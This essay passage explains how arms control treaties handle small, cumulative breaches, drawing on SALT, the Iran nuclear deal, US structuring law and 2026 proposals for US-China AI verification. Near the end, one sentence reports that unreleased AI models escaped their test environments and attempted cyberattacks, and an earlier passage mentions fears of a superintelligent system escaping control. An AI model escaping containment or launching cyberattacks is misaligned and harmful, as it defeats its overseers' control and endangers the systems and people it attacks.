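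Iklé therefore wanted governments to be ready for a "double sacrifice": spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. A government might plausibly do this after a secret series of nuclear tests, but is unlikely to do so over a late declaration. A violator that keeps each breach small makes the threat of retaliation hard to believe, and *Salami Tactics* lists costly retaliation as one of the conditions that favour the method.

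Roberts adds two difficulties that have grown since 1961. Many treaties now have dozens of parties, and a breach may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. Restoring the balance may also be impossible, or not worth doing. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and would not rebuild them in response to Russia's breach of the ban.

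### Which breaches deserve a response

American officials have used two standards for deciding which violations matter. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which also covered breaches with no military effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The administration argued that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union seemed to break treaties at will.

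In practice the standards were close. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, defended the INF Treaty in 1988 by arguing that the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. He claimed high but not perfect confidence.

The physicist Allan Krass made a strong case for judging breaches by their military significance in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Inspectors see only a small part of the military competition, and they constantly find ambiguities. If governments treat every ambiguity as equally serious, they soon stop trusting the agreement, and their accusations make the next ambiguity look worse. Krass wanted a standing commission of experts to handle such questions quietly before anyone made a charge. The superpowers already had one, though Roberts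 recalls that an American defence secretary called it "a diplomatic carpet" for sweeping Soviet violations under. Krass also conceded that verification does little to deter a party from stretching limits slightly to test the other side's response.

Critics had already pointed out this weakness during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), whose first agreements capped American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972. In February 1978 the State Department assured the Senate that it would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) replied that this statement gave little assurance about incremental violations and their cumulative effect.

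The evidence was mixed. The Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, but admitted this before the Americans complained. It replaced one missile with another almost 50 per cent larger, which broke only a definition that the Americans had announced on their own. A rule let each side enlarge its silos by 10 to 15 per cent, and American negotiators understood this to apply to only one dimension. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider increases its volume by 52 per cent.

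In the most telling case, the Soviet Union seemed to be testing air-defence radars against ballistic missiles, which the treaty forbade. It stopped after the United States objected, but by then it had run more than a dozen tests. The Heritage Foundation thought these were enough to collect the data the Soviet Union wanted. If so, the Soviet Union complied as soon as anyone complained but still benefited from the tests.

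These cases have no common unit, so nobody could have added them up to show that the balance had shifted. But they show the danger of judging the significance of each violation by itself. The test of significance works better if governments apply it to the violations together and to their trend. In *The New START Treaty*, an American official defending the treaty before a Senate committee took roughly this approach, saying that inspections would also detect activities that posed no immediate risk but could lead to one if they went unnoticed.

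The best argument for acting on every breach is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle after six years of American objections. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet Union first offered to stop building it if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and England. It then offered to remove the equipment but keep the buildings, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States refused all three.

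However, the United States did very little to punish the Soviet Union. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. Persistence and a change of leadership in Moscow were enough without heavier penalties. A government can therefore raise every breach without penalizing each one.

A state that detects many small breaches may read too much into them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. The more damage a technology could do, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst scenario. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the corresponding fears are that a superintelligent system will escape control and that a rival will cross a critical threshold first.

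A suspicious government could see a training run 2 per cent over the limit as the start of a breakout. Mistaken accusations can damage an agreement for years, as the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests did. A more sensible policy is to record and question every breach, and to base penalties on the confirmed total.

### Material breach in treaty law

International law has its own threshold, the "material breach." Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a breach of a treaty between two states allows the injured state to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

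If one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others can end or suspend the treaty if they all agree. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, any of them may suspend its own obligations, a provision that suits disarmament treaties.

A breach is material if a state improperly repudiates the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The definition mentions the importance of the provision but not the size of the violation. Under a literal reading, one missile over a central limit is a material breach, while a hundred late notifications may not be. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough.

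Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not say whether small breaches can be added together. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the convention, addressed series of acts in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 15 of that text allows several acts to form a single breach if the obligation defines the wrong as an aggregate, as with genocide. Negotiators who want small breaches to count together should therefore define the cumulative violation in the treaty. Without such a clause, an injured state can still argue that repeated violations have defeated the treaty's purpose, but the violator will insist on discussing them one by one.

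A state can also lose rights by staying silent. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows about a breach can no longer invoke it if its conduct amounts to acquiescence. A government that decides to let a small breach pass should at least object in writing.

States have even less legal recourse against lawful accumulation. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had spent about a year building works to divert the river, and Hungary ended their treaty in May 1992. The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October, so Hungary had acted too early. A state that assembles permitted equipment for a later breakout could similarly argue that it has not yet broken its treaty.

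Even when Article 60 applies, ending or suspending a treaty is a poor response to a small breach, because it may free the violator from the limits too. The United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018, and the later U.S. withdrawal from the treaty left Russia free to deploy more of the missiles it had banned.

### Rules agreed in advance

Negotiators can make small breaches less attractive by deciding beforehand how to count them and how to respond. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and possible responses before signing an agreement. They acknowledge that a government may not want others to know it is preparing for cheating, but argue that this knowledge would help deter cheating.

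A cumulative cap applies one limit to the sum of all steps. An AI treaty could add up all the compute that cooperating developers use on a model, and a rate limit could use a moving 12-month total. Honest errors also add up, so the rule needs a stated allowance for measurement error and a way to correct the record.

Parties that operate close to a cap will sometimes exceed it by accident. Russia may have exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Crews routinely take missiles in and out of service, and without inspections it was harder to tell a deliberate excess from poor bookkeeping.

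Negotiators can also set the limit well below the dangerous amount. If *D* is that amount, *r* is the fastest rate at which a violator could add to its stock, and *t* is the time that the other parties need to detect a breach and act, the limit should be no higher than

*D* − *r* × *t*

If 8 kg of plutonium is dangerous and detection and response together take nine months, a violator adding 0.5 kg a month could add 4.5 kg in that time, so the treaty should limit the stock to 3.5 kg. At 1 kg a month, the violator could add 9 kg, so no limit on the stock would be low enough and the treaty would also have to restrict the rate of production.

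The 2015 Iran deal capped both the number of centrifuges and the stockpile of enriched uranium. The 202 kg of uranium it permitted contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

A wide margin makes honest errors fairly harmless. The deal also limited Iran's stock of heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors use, to about 130 tonnes. Iran exceeded this limit by 0.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 0.1 tonnes that November. It sent the excess abroad both times, and the deal continued. But a margin also makes deliberate breaches look trivial. Under a strict test of military significance, governments might ignore everything between the legal limit and the dangerous amount, and the margin would then no longer provide any protection.

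Penalties that rise with the total can prevent this, if they rise smoothly. Suppose each extra kilogram is worth 1 unit to a violator, and the other parties detect it and respond 80 per cent of the time. By the formula above, to deter the violator they have to remove the excess and impose a penalty of more than 0.25 units for each kilogram. A penalty of 0.3 units per kilogram deters the first kilogram as well as the fiftieth. A single penalty imposed once the excess reaches 10 kg would leave smaller excesses unpunished, and a violator who had already incurred it would have no reason to stop.

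Smooth penalties are also easier on honest parties, because a small error draws only a small penalty and a party that gives up the excess faces no further penalty. Small penalties are also less of a burden to impose, so the threat is easier to believe. But a rich violator might accept them and keep the excess. If the last few kilograms complete a bomb, they are worth far more than the first few, and the penalty has to rise just as steeply.

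Automatic penalties address the problem of governments that keep postponing a decision on how to respond. But they are also the harshest response for honest parties if an unconfirmed alarm can trigger them, because compliant parties set off alarms too. Penalties should apply only when inspectors have confirmed the figure and the party has had time to explain or undo the excess.

### Snapback in the Iran deal

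The best-known automatic penalty is snapback, which was part of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. New UN sanctions normally need nine votes in the 15-member Security Council, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Under the resolution that endorsed the deal, any participating state could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a decision to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return on their own.

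The Iran nuclear deal's dispute procedure gave Iran time to correct an honest mistake before anyone went to the UN Security Council. A state with a complaint had to take it first to a joint commission and then usually to foreign ministers, a process that would last about five weeks unless the parties agreed to extend it.

Snapback still did not stop Iran from gradually exceeding the limits. The text did not define "significant" or set a numerical threshold for it. Every breach also carried the same penalty, because the procedure restored all six earlier resolutions at once. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, so a government that used snapback over a few kilograms of uranium would probably have destroyed the agreement.

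Iran first exceeded the 2015 nuclear deal's uranium limits in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not notify the UN Security Council until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. The deadline seems to have influenced them more than any particular stockpile level.

A disagreement about who could use the snapback procedure had already damaged it. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and most of the UN Security Council refused to recognise the attempt. A better procedure would name the parties that could start it and would restore sanctions in stages, with each stage tied to a confirmed total of violations.

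### Splitting as an offence

American banking law addresses people who split a large amount to stay below a threshold. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. They must also add together transactions they know one person made on the same day, so two deposits of $6,000 lead to a report.

Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of five days stays below the daily reporting threshold. But splitting transactions to avoid a report has been a crime, known as structuring, since 1986. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, even if the money is legal.

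Requiring proof of purpose protects honest customers. A shopkeeper who happens to take in $9,000 a day commits no offence by banking it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

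Enforcement was much harsher on honest people than the definition suggests. The Internal Revenue Service seized bank accounts because of their deposit patterns, using a civil procedure that required no criminal charge. A 2017 Treasury audit found that the money was legal in about nine in ten sampled cases. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime.

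An AI treaty could copy both parts of the law. It could count related training runs together, whatever the developer intended, and also forbid developers to split work to avoid a limit. Like New York's clause on groups acting in concert, the second rule would cover companies that coordinated their work but not those that independently improved a published model.

It would be much harder to prove a state's purpose than a bank customer's. Prosecutors can demand records and question witnesses, while inspectors depend on what the state hands over and on intelligence that other governments may not want to reveal. The lesson of the seizures is that a suspicious pattern justifies closer inspection, but a penalty should require better evidence.

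### Agreements between the United States and China

Several proposals in 2026 dealt with how the two leading AI powers might check and enforce limits. Panda and McKeon point out that people who draw on nuclear history often confuse two systems. The IAEA checks that a country's civil nuclear programmes stay civil, whereas the parties to an arms control agreement judge each other's compliance. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably work like arms control, so each government would have to decide for itself whether a series of small breaches justified a response. Panda and McKeon expect politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology, as it was with nuclear weapons.

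*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other country can test. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Some of the methods are more mature than others, and the researchers call for more testing and for talks with officials and companies. Concrete claims would especially help governments respond to small breaches, because a general promise to be careful is too vague for them to count violations and add them up.

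In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use what they call the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The article appeared after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, which they did after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

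That threat is meant to bring China into an agreement. Once an agreement exists, trade restrictions could help enforce it. Governments can tighten them gradually as a confirmed total rises and relax them when the violator gives up its gains, which is harder to do with a military response or withdrawal from the treaty. However, trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, and the other side can retaliate. They would deter violations only if China expected to avoid them by complying. If Washington restricted trade for other reasons, cheating would bring almost no extra penalty.

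The governments themselves have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports both sides' accounts. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side has announced a limit on compute or capability, a way to verify one, or a penalty for exceeding it.
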